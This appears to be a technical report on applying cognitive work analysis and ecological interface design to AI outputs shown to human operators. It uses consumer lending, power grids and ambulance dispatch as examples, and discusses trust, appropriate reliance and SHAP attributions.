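# Presenting AI model signals to human operators in terms of goals and constraints

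## Background: operators, model signals and the structure of work

Many jobs now require people to act on the output of an AI system, such as a default score shown to a loan officer or a proposed route shown to an air traffic controller. How to present this output so that people can relate it to the goals and constraints of their work is a problem in human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment and working conditions to the people who use them. The main methods, cognitive work analysis and ecological interface design, grew out of research on nuclear power plants that began in the 1960s. Few studies have yet applied them to machine-learning systems.

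A loan officer's screen gives an applicant a 25% chance of default and lists the inputs that moved the figure most: a high ratio of debt to income, two late payments last year, and eight months in the current job. Even if all of this is accurate, the officer cannot tell whether 25% is over the bank's limit, which might be a ceiling on expected losses or on the share of high-risk loans in the portfolio, because the model's output doesn't include it. The officer also cannot tell which goal is at stake. The loan might lose money at the interest rate on offer, make money but push the portfolio over its limit on high-risk loans, or do neither and still raise a question under consumer-protection law. The list of inputs also gives the officer little help in deciding what to do. Nobody can change the applicant's late payments. The officer could offer a smaller loan or ask for a guarantor, but nothing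 on the screen connects those options to the 25%.

In this report, an operator is anyone who supervises or acts on the output of an AI system while doing a job, including the loan officer as well as control-room staff. A model signal is anything that a model, or a tool applied to it, produces about a case, such as a prediction, a confidence value, a proposed action or a reading of the model's internal state. The list of inputs on the loan screen is a set of feature attributions, which are numbers showing how much each input moved the model's output in this case. The work domain is what the operator acts on or manages, described independently of any particular task or user. The loan officer's work domain is the loan portfolio, not the job of approving loans.

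A constraint is a limit or lawful relation that holds in the work domain. *Cognitive Work Analysis* (Naikar, 2011) describes constraints as the boundary between behaviour that is possible or acceptable and behaviour that is not, with many courses of action left open inside it. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) calls physical laws causal constraints and human rules intentional constraints. It illustrates the intentional kind with a household that wants to save money. If average income is $500 a week and average spending is $450, a hobby that costs $100 a week breaks the constraint because spending would exceed income. The constraints in lending are mostly intentional. This matters for a display because a loan officer can exceed a lending limit and a board can change it at short notice, whereas a pump cannot violate the conservation of mass.

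### Five levels of description

Before designers can show operators the constraints of a work domain, they have to find them, usually with the abstraction hierarchy. This tool came out of work by Jens Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. In the early 1960s the group was studying the reliability of nuclear reactor equipment and found that accidents happened even with extremely reliable hardware. According to Naikar, the group then reviewed 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of these cases. The errors arose in situations that designers could not have foreseen, and in nearly all cases the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system.

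In a later field study, six professional technicians thought aloud while they looked for faults in eight types of electronic instrument. They kept shifting their view of the equipment, from what it was for to what it was made of, and from the whole to single components. Rasmussen built the hierarchy on these shifts, so it began as a description of how skilled people reason about equipment. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) also set out an engineering rationale for it in *Ecological Interface Design*. When a plant is working properly, its variables obey a set of relations. A fault breaks at least one of those relations, so an operator detects a fault by noticing that a relation no longer holds. The operator can notice this only if the display shows every variable in the relation. Since nobody knows in advance which relation will break, the display has to cover every relation that bears on the system's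 goals.

In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) work through the levels for DURESS, a simulated process with two heated water reservoirs. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while each supplies enough water to meet outside demand. The controls are six valves, two pumps and two heaters. The table gives the five levels for the 40 °C reservoir, along with Naikar and colleagues' alternative names, which suit offices and households better than the originals.

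| Level | What it describes | In DURESS | Alternative name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Water at 40 °C, and enough of it to meet demand | Functional purposes |
| Abstract function | The laws or priorities behind the purposes | Conservation of mass and energy: what comes in, what goes out, what stays | Values and priority measures |
| Generalised function | The general functions that serve them | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water | Purpose-related functions |
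| Physical function | The components and what they can do | Settings and capacities of valves, pumps and heaters | Object-related processes |
| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | Layout and appearance of the same equipment | Physical objects |

All five levels describe the same system, and means–ends links join each level to its neighbours. An item's upward links show why it is there, and its downward links show how it can be achieved. A heater (physical function) exists to supply heat (generalised function), heat enters the energy balance (abstract function), and the energy balance determines whether the water reaches 40 °C (functional purpose). An item may have several links in either direction. For example, either of the two pipelines that feed the system can supply either reservoir, so the operator can route water around a blocked pump, but opening a valve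 for one reservoir may leave too little water for the other.

The second level is the least familiar of the five, and in DURESS it consists of equations. The volume of water V in a reservoir changes at the rate

dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ

where W_in and W_out are the mass flows in and out and ρ is the density of water. The temperature T depends on the total energy E in the reservoir and on the volume:

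T = E / (V ρ c)

where c is the specific heat of water. Volume appears in both equations, so the operator cannot treat the two goals separately. If a reservoir at 40 °C takes in its own volume of water at 20 °C, with the heater off and the outlet shut, it ends at 30 °C. Someone who was only trying to raise the water level has now missed the temperature target. A diagram of pipes and valves gives no warning of this, because the conflict exists at the level of mass and energy and the diagram stops at the equipment.

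The links also give operators an order in which to search for a fault. Suppose the temperature drifts for no obvious reason. The operator first checks whether the volume or the energy has changed. If the energy has changed, the operator checks whether the change is in the energy entering or the energy leaving. If it is in the energy entering, the only possible sources are the feedwater and the heater. The operator can narrow the search this way without having seen the fault before.

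Five levels is a convention that has worked well for process control. Vicente and Rasmussen expected the number of levels and their content to vary with the domain. They also said that designers cannot build the hierarchy without knowing the constraints that govern the system. The hierarchy can still be used with machine learning because it describes the work domain, not the inner workings of a large model, which no one can write down as a pair of equations. A bank, for example, knows a good deal about its own lending limits and sources of loss even when its scoring model is opaque.

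### The five phases of cognitive work analysis

The abstraction hierarchy is part of a larger method, cognitive work analysis, which describes what shapes and limits work without prescribing one way to do it. The method has five phases. The first, work domain analysis, describes the purposes, functions and resources of the domain, and the abstraction hierarchy is its main tool. Control task analysis identifies the activity that the domain requires, such as deciding on an application or reviewing a loan in arrears. Strategies analysis describes the different ways to do that activity. Social organisation and cooperation analysis covers who does which part of the work and how they coordinate. Worker competencies analysis identifies the perceptual and cognitive abilities people need for the work.

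The method differs most clearly from ordinary task analysis in its first phase, work domain analysis. Naikar and colleagues use the example of a house. An analyst who records what the residents do will find that they come in through the front door. An analyst who records the walls, doors and windows can also work out how the residents could get in if somebody forgot the keys. This second description does not depend on which events the analyst happened to watch, so it also holds for events that nobody has watched yet. That is an advantage for work with AI, because a model's training data offer the least guidance in unusual cases. However, a work domain analysis does not tell a newcomer what to do first, so the later phases have to supply that.

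### Ecological interface design

Around 1990 Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente turned part of this analysis into a way of designing displays, called ecological interface design. Work domain analysis produces a list of constraints but doesn't specify how to display them. Ecological interface design makes the constraints visible on the screen, so that an operator can see directly whether they hold and still has support for working out an unfamiliar problem. The word "ecological" comes from James Gibson's ecological psychology, which studies perception through the relation between an organism and its surroundings.

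Vicente and Rasmussen were reacting against control rooms in which every sensor had its own dial. In their 1990 paper, they ask the reader to imagine tying a pair of shoes that way. The laces are out of reach and out of sight. The person types commands to move two robotic arms and reads 15 meters, which give the separate x, y and z coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. The meters in principle provide all the information needed, but the job is nearly impossible because the person has to work out in their head how the numbers relate. A default score above a column of feature attributions similarly gives one number per input and leaves the reader to work out the relations. It has the further drawback that feature attributions measure what influenced the model's output, whereas the dials measured the plant itself.

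The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant illustrates a subtler problem with isolated indicators. The operators judged the total amount of cooling water from the level in one vessel, the pressuriser. This normally worked, but during the accident the coolant reached boiling conditions and steam spaces formed, so the level no longer tracked the amount of water. The operators kept reading it as they always had. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the operators had a workable rule but could not see the conditions it depended on, and that the display should have shown directly that the coolant had reached boiling conditions. A model's confidence value can have the same problem. It may be a good guide for cases like those in the training data and a poor one elsewhere, and operators cannot tell which from the value alone.

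Ecological interface design begins with the domain, whereas designers often begin by asking users how they think about their work and then fit the display to the answer. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) recommends the approach for generative systems, but describes it as making the system perform consistently with operators' mental models, preferences and expectations. John Flach, who helped to develop ecological interface design, takes nearly the opposite view in *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), where he says the aim is to shape operators' mental models rather than match them. His example is a landing display that shows pilots the aircraft's potential and kinetic energy. The idea came from aeronautical engineers, who had found that automatic controllers were more stable when they used energy as feedback. Interviews with pilots would not have produced it, and most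 pilots doubted that it would help.

Flach's reading fits the founding papers better. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted the display to be an "externalized mental model" of how the process works, physically correct whether or not any operator already thought that way. This gives designers a good deal of power and exposes operators to the designers' mistakes. The same paper describes an experiment on management decisions in which one group used a decision tree that the experimenter had deliberately left incomplete, and another group had no diagram. The group with the tree did worse because its members assumed the tree covered the whole problem. A loan display that shows only four of five limits could mislead operators in the same way.

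The first uses were in process control, where physics supplies most of the constraints, with DURESS as the test bed. An early experiment, summarised by Vicente and Rasmussen, compared a display of component settings and goal variables with one that covered every level of the hierarchy, and asked experts and novices to diagnose faults they had not been told to expect. Naikar reports that researchers then moved to a simulated cooling system for a nuclear plant and, by 2008, to industrial-scale problems in petrochemicals and nuclear power. In 1992 Vicente and Rasmussen considered it an open question whether the approach would extend beyond process control. Work in aviation, medicine and military command has since partly answered it, though Naikar counted only one or two controlled experiments for each of these newer kinds of system. The constraints in most of this work came from plants, aircraft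 and patients. A learned model adds its own estimates about the domain, and success with DURESS does not establish that operators will handle those estimates well.

### Trust, reliance and the trouble with "more"

A better display should help operators use an AI system well, and research on automation gives good reasons not to judge its success by whether they trust the system more. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, and fairly often it doesn't match trust, for instance when an operator trusts a system but has no time to switch it on.

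Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust in a system and the system's reliability. Operators can trust a system too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its navigation system too much and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automatic controllers too little and lost much of the benefit by rejecting them.

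Calibration in this sense applies to the system as a whole, or at best to one of its functions. The loan officer decides about one applicant at a time, which requires a stricter notion, appropriate reliance. This means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which applies these ideas to lawyers who use AI tools, reduces appropriate reliance to the rates at which people accept correct output and catch incorrect output.

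Raising trust is the wrong target because it increases overreliance as it reduces underreliance. Suppose a model is right about 80 applications out of 100, and a sceptical officer accepts its output half the time, more or less at random. The officer then accepts 40 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones. If the officer trusted the model completely, they would accept all 80 correct outputs and all 20 wrong ones, so underreliance would fall to zero and overreliance would double. Whether the bank would be better off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. An officer who could usually tell correct outputs from wrong ones might accept 76 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, a result that changing the officer's general level of trust could not produce.

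Recent experiments find both underreliance and overreliance on AI in the same people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams could consult two AI systems while answering quiz questions. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities for an AI to correct them, and an AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. These percentages have different bases, so they do not show that underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, overreliance rose above 10%. When a team had a wrong answer and one AI confirmed it, underreliance rose to 64.5%, because teams trusted the AI that agreed with them and passed over correct advice from the other. A single scale from distrust to trust cannot represent this effect, in which trust in one system causes underreliance on another.

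*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that studies measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting how many times people go along with the AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found only 22 studies among 729 search results that met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance. They cite recent evidence that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A finding that operators "trusted the system more" with a new display is therefore weak evidence that the display is good, and may be evidence of harm.

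Operators need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the constraints of the work domain can supply part of it. If a proposed loan would take the portfolio over a limit, the loan officer can turn it down without knowing how accurate the model is. But this check catches an error only when the output violates a constraint. If the model estimates an applicant's risk at 25% when the true risk is 35%, and the bank's ceiling is 40%, every limit on the screen will appear to hold.

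## Modelling the work that the AI takes part in

Analysts can model the work domain that the AI acts on, the pipeline of data and software that produces the AI's output, or both, with explicit links between the two. What operators can see on a display depends on this choice. For example, a description of the loan portfolio cannot represent a risk estimate that is too low but breaks no lending limit, because that fault is in the scoring model.

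### Where to draw the boundary

In lending, a model of the work domain covers the money the bank has lent, the repayments and losses, and the bank's legal duties to borrowers. A display built on it lets a loan officer see whether a proposed loan fits the limits, which goal it threatens and what else the officer could offer. The model stays valid when the bank changes its scoring software, because the software isn't part of it. For the same reason, it leaves out everything that could be wrong with the score. If the bank's income records stopped updating in March, the portfolio display would look the same.

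*Up and down the abstraction hierarchy*, by the software engineer Lorin, describes a system that moves new software releases from testing into production at each of the hierarchy's five levels. The top level is the system's purpose, which is to take each release through the stages that the service's owner has specified. Below that are the control loops that check whether a version may advance, then a queue, a database and a workflow manager, then the specific products used for these, and finally the source files and server clusters. Engineers describe correct operation from the top down but explain faults from the bottom up, so when an alarm reports a sudden drop in the rate of checks, Lorin first asks whether somebody has just changed the code, which is at the bottom level.

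*A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms* (Obolonkova, 2025) applies the hierarchy to a machine-learning text classifier and links the classifier's features and coefficients to higher-level functions. A pipeline model of this kind can help an engineer or auditor find a data feed that has stopped working or a group of people for whom the model is less accurate. It is much less useful to a loan officer. Because the pipeline exists to produce good estimates, its hierarchy has no entry for the bank's ceiling on losses, and the officer cannot tell whether a fault in the pipeline matters for the loan under review.

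The two models connect wherever an output of the pipeline represents a quantity in the work domain. For example, the scoring pipeline outputs the probability of default, which is one of the factors that determine the portfolio's expected losses. The portfolio's records in turn become the pipeline's training data, so connecting the models reveals a loop that neither shows alone. The bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so today's refusals limit the data available to train the next version of the scoring model.

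Power-grid operators worked with estimates of this kind well before the current wave of machine learning. *Human Factors of Electric Transmission, Past, Present, & Future?* (Hilliard, 2018) describes software that estimates the state of the grid by fitting sensor readings, feeds from neighbouring networks and manual overrides to an engineering model. Other programs use the estimate to simulate possible failures and to monitor limits that no instrument measures, so a bad sensor reading can affect all of their results. Hilliard found that operators "babysit" the automation, including feeding it data, monitoring it and cleaning up after it. A model of this work that covered only lines and generators would miss much of what can go wrong in the control room.

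Analysts can widen the boundary further to include the operators, as *Integrating operator function in work domain analysis of electric grid operations* does to study failures that cascade through a grid. Including them makes sense in a simulation, because operators may stop a cascade or make it worse. In a model meant for a display, it risks mixing the grid's limits with the staff's current habits, which work domain analysis is meant to keep separate.

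For most operators, it is sensible to start by modelling the work domain and those parts of the pipeline that could make a displayed quantity wrong without anyone noticing. For the loan officer, these might be the age of the income data and the range of applicants in the training data. Analysts should also mark every quantity in the domain model as measured, calculated or estimated by an AI. The full pipeline model is for people who maintain or audit the system. This division is based on argument, not on experiments comparing the three choices.

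The model also needs an outer boundary. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set this boundary by listing the people, systems and conditions outside the system that interact with it, including regulators and the physical environment. A workable rule for lending is to include whatever the officer can change and whatever limits those changes. National unemployment is then outside the boundary, as a disturbance that affects the portfolio through borrowers' incomes.

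### Building and checking the model

Documents are the easiest source to use. A bank's credit policy, its contracts and the law state most of the intentional constraints in lending. They don't show which limits staff treat as firm or how the limits interact under difficult conditions, so analysts also need to interview or observe staff. Tran, Hilliard and Jamieson (2017), in *Keeping the Lights On Across the Continent*, built a grid model from interviews, focus groups and observations, then used it to work out what information new displays should show. Incident reports add events that experts forget to mention because they have happened only once.

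It is easiest to fill in the top and bottom levels first, because staff can usually name the purposes of their work and the things they handle. The middle levels take longer. The most common mistake is to list actions. Wong (1997), in *The Ecological Approach to Interface Design in Intentional Domains*, borrows an example from Vicente: a fireplace and a furnace are structural means of keeping warm, whereas lighting a fire is an action. Only the structural means belong in the hierarchy. In lending, "repayment from income" can stay, but "approve the application" should come out because it is an action.

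Drawing the means–ends links exposes gaps. An entry with no upward link either serves no purpose or serves one that nobody wrote down. An entry with no downward link may be an aspiration that the organisation has no means of meeting, which is worth knowing before anyone displays it to operators. Wong also describes a second dimension, from whole to part. For a bank, this might run from the portfolio to a segment, such as car loans, to a single loan. Some constraints apply at only one of these scales. For example, a limit on the share of high-risk loans cannot apply to a single loan.

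The analysts then trace past incidents through the model. Suppose a factory closes and fifty borrowers who worked there default within two months, although each loan looked sound when the bank made it. The trace runs from lost wages to missed repayments. If the model covers only the risk of individual loans, the trace stops there, because nothing in the model represents that all fifty incomes had one source. The analysts have to add that dependence, along with any limit the bank sets on it. They should also set some incidents aside while they build the model, since it will fit the cases they had in mind. Even then, a successful trace shows only that the model covers that incident.

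### A small hierarchy for lending

In *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Dikmen began with a work domain analysis of credit approval to find where knowledge of lending could supplement an AI's explanations, then tested the idea with participants. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), an experiment on peer-to-peer lending, also used domain knowledge that expert decision makers had identified. The hierarchy below illustrates the same approach for a portfolio of consumer loans and is not Dikmen's own model.

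| Level | Entries for a consumer-loan portfolio |
|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Profitable lending; a solvent bank; lawful and fair treatment of borrowers |
| Values and priority measures | Expected loss against interest income; share of high-risk loans against its ceiling; affordability for the borrower; equal treatment of similar applicants |
| Purpose-related functions | Provision of credit; repayment from income; recovery after default; spreading of risk across borrowers |
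| Object-related processes | The effect of a loan's size, length and interest rate; the borrower's capacity to pay; the cover that a guarantee or pledged property provides |
| Physical objects | Contracts, accounts, applicants' records, guarantors, pledged property |

The second level holds a relation that does some of the work that the mass and energy equations do in DURESS:

expected loss = p × s × E

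Here p is the probability of default, s is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover after a default, and E is the amount outstanding when the default happens. For a $10,000 loan with nothing yet repaid, a p of 25% and an s of 60% give an expected loss of $1,500. A guarantor who cuts s to 20% reduces the expected loss to $500 without changing p. The guarantor is an entry at the bottom level, and the loan officer's screen did not show the links that run up from it to the cover that the guarantee provides, then to recovery after default, then to expected loss, and then to profit.

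Other links reveal conflicts. A higher interest rate brings in more income but raises the instalments, which makes the loan less affordable and can increase the probability of default. The officer needs to see both effects to choose a rate.

Open Education Alberta's textbook *Consumer Credit Analysis* teaches the "five Cs" of character, capacity, capital, credit and collateral, and uses debt-service ratios to judge whether a borrower can repay. The list describes what a lender should look at, so it belongs to the task and can't be used directly as a hierarchy like this one. Capacity translates easily into repayment from income, and collateral into recovery after default. Character doesn't translate, because it is a conclusion somebody draws about an applicant from records. A default score is the same sort of conclusion, and the work model should mark both as estimates.

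### Where the AI enters the decision

The hierarchy does not specify who decides, in what order, or on what information. To address this, Dikmen applied the next two phases of cognitive work analysis, control task analysis and strategies analysis, to findings from an investing task in which participants had an AI assistant. The analyses produced decision ladders and information flow maps.

A decision ladder maps the steps from noticing something to acting on it. On the way up, a person is alerted, observes and works out what state things are in. At the top, they weigh options against goals. On the way down, they choose a task, plan a procedure and carry it out. People often skip the top. Wong's example is a pedestrian who finds gravel on the footpath. If this has happened before, she treads carefully. If the gravel is deep and she is wearing high heels, she compares a few routes using simple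 rules, such as whether she would slip. She goes through the whole ladder only if workmen have dug up the path and there has been an accident, because she then has to reconsider her goals.

An AI can enter at any of these steps, and people tend to skip the steps before the one where it enters. A chart of an applicant's income supports observation and leaves the interpretation to the officer, while a default score is already an interpretation. A recommendation to decline comes after the weighing of goals, so an officer who follows it may never consider whether a smaller loan would have served both sides. Time pressure makes these shortcuts more likely. In the electricity market that Hilliard observed, software issued new instructions every five minutes and operators had two minutes to review them.

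Bank interviews by the Berlin research institute HIIG show that the AI's actual role in a decision can differ from its apparent one. When the model's signal is yellow, the recommendation is unclear and the case goes to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff can see the credit scores but have no authority over clear cases. The signal therefore determines who decides before anyone has weighed the case. A better explanation on the front-desk screen would reach people who mostly cannot act on it, and a wrong signal that looks clear would bypass the analysts this routing relies on. In one exception, an adviser had assumed that parents on parental leave could not get a mortgage, until a caseworker said to process the application manually. Because the adviser asked a colleague, the case went back up the decision ladder to the step where people weigh goals.

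Information flow maps record the different strategies that people use for the same activity. Each map traces how a person gets from the information they have to a result. Dikmen found from interviews that participants used the AI in their decisions in several ways. As an illustration, one investor might read the AI's recommendation first and look for reasons to reject it, and would need evidence against it. Another might choose a loan alone and then check whether the AI agrees, and would do better not to see the recommendation before choosing. A third might let the AI draw up a shortlist, and would need to know what it left out. A single decision ladder would not separate these needs. Dikmen's participants were non-experts in a simulated task, so a bank would have to repeat this part of the analysis with its own staff.

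### A power grid and an intelligence desk

The model becomes large at industrial scale. Hilliard, Brath and Jamieson (2024), in *Work Domain Analysis of Electric Transmission Networks and Operation*, needed 193 concepts to cover the distinctions that experts at a North American grid organisation use, from equipment, weather and fuel up to stability and reliability. To keep the model manageable, they divided it by concept and by how the parts of a network connect, and tied general examples to particular grids. Readers can browse the model online in an interactive version. The team has used it to align the conventions of technical drawings and to design new overview displays.

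None of this shows that the model helps operators judge an AI. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list it among frameworks for decision support, alongside GridOptions, an AI-based tool already in use in a control room. GridOptions proposes plans to relieve congested power lines up to 24 hours ahead, and compares them on grid security and on how complicated they are to carry out. Both criteria would fit naturally in the upper levels of a grid hierarchy, and an operator could then follow a plan down to the switches it would change. However, Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the current version of GridOptions as a standalone tool with a simple interface.

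In work on intelligence analysis, Hepenstal, Kodagoda and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic transparency of conversational agents*, proposed a framework for making algorithms transparent to defence analysts, with a conversational agent as the example. The framework relates the machine's reasoning to the analyst's, so the analyst should get an explanation of each answer and also be able to see what the system did and interpret it in context. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *What are you thinking?*, then built a prototype named Pan, which answers questions in criminal investigations. If an analyst asks Pan who else used a suspect's phone and gets no names, there may be no such person, or Pan may have searched only one database or interpreted the question too narrowly. An analyst who cannot see which of these happened could drop a good lead.

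Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations*, began the design of Pan with a cognitive task analysis rather than a work domain analysis. They studied how analysts think when they retrieve information. The resulting design closely matched analysts' reasoning, but a design based on familiar enquiries may not cope with an unfamiliar one. Conversational agents normally recognise a fixed set of request types, known as intentions, and fail easily on other requests. The team addressed this by letting Pan evolve new intentions.

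The grid model's boundary encloses the domain, while the transparency framework's encloses the agent and its user's reasoning. An analyst working with Pan may understand exactly what it searched and still overlook a constraint on the investigation, such as a duty to follow leads that point away from the suspect. The grid model has the opposite gap, since an operator could know every limit on the network without knowing why a tool proposed a plan.

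### Domains without physical laws

Sceptics can object that the method works in power plants because physical laws always hold. Offices, courts and hiring departments have few such fixed relations. A manager may rewrite a job description halfway through a search, and a judge may have good reason to depart from a guideline. A broken rule in these settings might be an error or a justified exception, and the display cannot show which. Many of the most important quantities, such as an applicant's suitability, cannot be measured directly.

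In 1997, Wong followed Rasmussen in sorting domains by how tightly their parts depend on each other. Process plants are at one end, and public information systems such as libraries, where users set their own goals, are at the other. General-purpose AI assistants seem closest to the library end. Ambulance dispatch falls between the two ends. What happens there depends on people's decisions, so nobody can calculate its future state as an engineer would calculate a reservoir's.

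To test the method, Wong drew an abstraction hierarchy for ambulance dispatch. The top level was the goal of sending ambulances to emergencies, and the second held two priorities, dispatching within three minutes and disrupting other work as little as possible. The third level listed call-taking, planning, dispatch and coordination, and the fourth listed activities such as recording the call and assigning an ambulance. The bottom level contained jobs, available ambulances, stations and a map of the region. He then imagined a train derailment and asked how a dispatcher would use the diagram. He concluded that it gave "very little guidance" and wondered whether he had drawn it incorrectly.

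His explanation was that plant operators control the system in the diagram, where the valves stay in place, whereas dispatchers control vehicles that move around outside it in response to outside events. He argued that dispatchers need a map of the terrain that shows where each unit is and what it is doing. The map should also show intentional constraints, just as army commanders draw the front line, their objectives and the defence lines they must hold.

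This reply to the objection is weaker than it might seem, because by Wong's own account the hierarchy failed his test. But the failure seems to come more from where the boundary was drawn than from a limit of the method. "Record call" and "assign ambulance" are actions, which the fireplace example rules out, and they describe the control room instead of the region that dispatchers manage. A hierarchy of the region might have timely care for patients as its purpose, and the three-minute target and the ambulance cover left in each district as its priorities. Below those would come transport and treatment, then the capacity and current job of each of the 42 ambulances, and finally roads and locations. After a derailment, a display built on this model could show how many ambulances each district can spare before its cover runs out.

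The redrawing does not resolve Wong's last doubt, which was how even a diagram of all 42 ambulances would help someone decide which ones to send. The diagram would show the options and how far each would compromise the stated priorities, but the dispatcher would still have to weigh faster help at the railway line against thinner cover elsewhere. In a power plant, physical laws limit such choices considerably.

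Domains without physical laws also differ from one another. Dispatch has distances and travel times. In lending, a bank's losses and balances have to add up whatever its board decides. Hiring has budgets, a fixed number of posts and equality law, but what matters most is how well somebody would do the job, and an employer never observes that for the people it rejects. Courts have time limits and maximum sentences but no agreed measure of a just outcome. In hiring and the courts, a display can still warn that a proposal would break a rule or set two goals against each other, but it gives operators much less help in catching a wrong prediction.

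Analysts in these fields should therefore record where each constraint comes from and who may waive it. If a display shows a bank's internal policy the same way as a sum that has to balance, officers may treat the policy as fixed and never ask for the kind of exception that the parents on leave received.

### Cost and disagreement

The analysis takes a lot of skilled time. For *Understanding Cognitive and Collaborative Work* (2011), a study of a grid control centre in the western United States, researchers observed 15 operators for about 90 hours in the first phase alone. Few organisations could justify this for every AI tool they buy. Modelling the domain is easier to justify than modelling the pipeline, because the purposes and limits of lending change slowly, while a supplier may replace a scoring model several times a year. A smaller bank could also limit the analysis to decisions with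 serious consequences. The work is still necessary when a bank buys a finished product. Lorin points out that off-the-shelf monitoring tools cannot supply the top levels of a hierarchy, because somebody first has to model what the particular system is for.

Competent analysts also produce different models of the same work. Wong's study of ambulance dispatch yielded two slightly different hierarchies. The second level seems to vary especially widely. Vicente and Rasmussen fill it with conservation laws, Naikar and colleagues with values and priorities, Wong with dispatch targets, and Lorin with control loops. These differences can change what operators see. If a bank's analysts followed Lorin, the second level might contain a process that checks affordability but no entry for how much loss the bank will accept.

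One way to handle this is for two analysts to model the work separately and then trace the same incidents through both models. They can leave differences in wording, but they need to resolve any difference that changes where a trace leads or which limits would appear on the screen. Sometimes they will find that people within the organisation disagree, for instance about whether equal treatment means equal approval rates or equal error rates across groups. Redrawing the diagram cannot resolve that disagreement, and if the analysts quietly pick one definition, loan officers will follow a policy that the bank did not choose.

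## Linking each model signal to a constraint and a goal

Once analysts have modeled the work, they can record what each AI signal means for it. A table with one row per signal is enough. Each row has six entries: what the signal measures, which quantity in the work domain it bears on, which constraint applies to that quantity, which goal is affected, what the operator can do, and how the signal can be wrong.

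The first entry has to define the signal more exactly than its name does. A "default risk of 25%" might mean the chance that a borrower misses three payments within a year, although the loan runs for five. Anyone who compares that figure with a limit on losses over the whole loan will underestimate the risk. Next, analysts look for the matching domain quantity in the abstraction hierarchy. If they can't find one, the signal describes the model and not the loan portfolio, so it should be shown to the people who maintain the model. If the quantity has no constraint, the operator has nothing to compare the signal with. If there is nothing the operator can do, the signal may be going to the wrong person, as with the front-desk staff in HIIG's bank interviews, who saw credit scores.

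The table applies this procedure to eight signals in consumer lending. The entries are illustrations, and a signal that is relevant to several goals would need several rows.

| Signal | What it measures | Domain quantity | Constraint | Goal affected | What the operator can do | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence value | Estimated chance of default within a stated period | Probability of default | Break-even point of the loan | Profitable lending | Change the terms, ask for a guarantor or decline | Scores don't match actual default rates; applicant is unlike the training data |
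| Feature attribution | Contribution of each input to the model's output | Borrower's capacity to pay, for income and debt inputs | Affordability | Fair treatment of borrowers | Check the records behind a large contribution | Correlated inputs; readers mistake it for a cause |
| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would reverse the output | Size and length of the loan, or existing debt | Break-even point; affordability | Profitable lending; fair treatment | Offer the changed loan | The change is impossible, or alters the score but not the risk |
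| Anomaly score | How unlike past cases this one is | Reliability of the applicant's records | Identity and fraud rules | A solvent bank; lawful lending | Verify documents or refer the case | Harmless cases can be rare, and fraud can look ordinary |
| Proposed action | What an agent would do next | Balances and terms after the action | Portfolio ceilings; borrowers' legal rights | Often several | Approve, change or stop it | The agent's objective leaves out a constraint |
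| Value estimate | Future reward the agent expects from an action | Money recovered, if the reward counts that | Expected loss against interest income | Profitable lending | Compare it with other actions | The reward leaves out a goal |
| Probe reading | A property that a classifier detects inside the model | Treatment of a customer by presumed status | Equal treatment of similar applicants | Lawful and fair treatment | Correct the reading or report it | The property is present but has no effect |
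| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Whether a learned internal pattern is active | A topic in the file, such as irregular income | Affordability | Fair treatment of borrowers | Read the passage that activated it | The description is wrong, or the pattern has no effect |

### From a default score to a lending limit

The attributions on the loan officer's screen could come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used method that divides a model's output among its inputs:

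f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Here f(x) is the output for case x, φ₀ is the average output over a reference group, and each remaining φ is the contribution of one of the d inputs. The contributions always add up to the output. Default models often work in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where contributions can add up without pushing the probability p below 0 or above 1. For the applicant with a 25% default score, the sum might be

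−2.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.3 = −1.1

The reference output of −2.2 corresponds to a default risk of about 10%. The high ratio of debt to income adds 0.9 and the two late payments add 0.5. Eight months in the current job subtracts 0.3, which could happen if many people in the reference group had only just started their jobs. The result, −1.1, corresponds to a risk of about 25%.

SHAP calculates the contributions with a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Suppose the model treats the combination of debt ratio and late payments as especially risky, so the debt ratio raises the log-odds by 0.6 if it is added before the late payments and by 1.2 if it is added after them. Its contribution is the average, 0.9. The late payments add 0.2 if they come first and 0.8 if they come second,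 so their contribution is 0.5.

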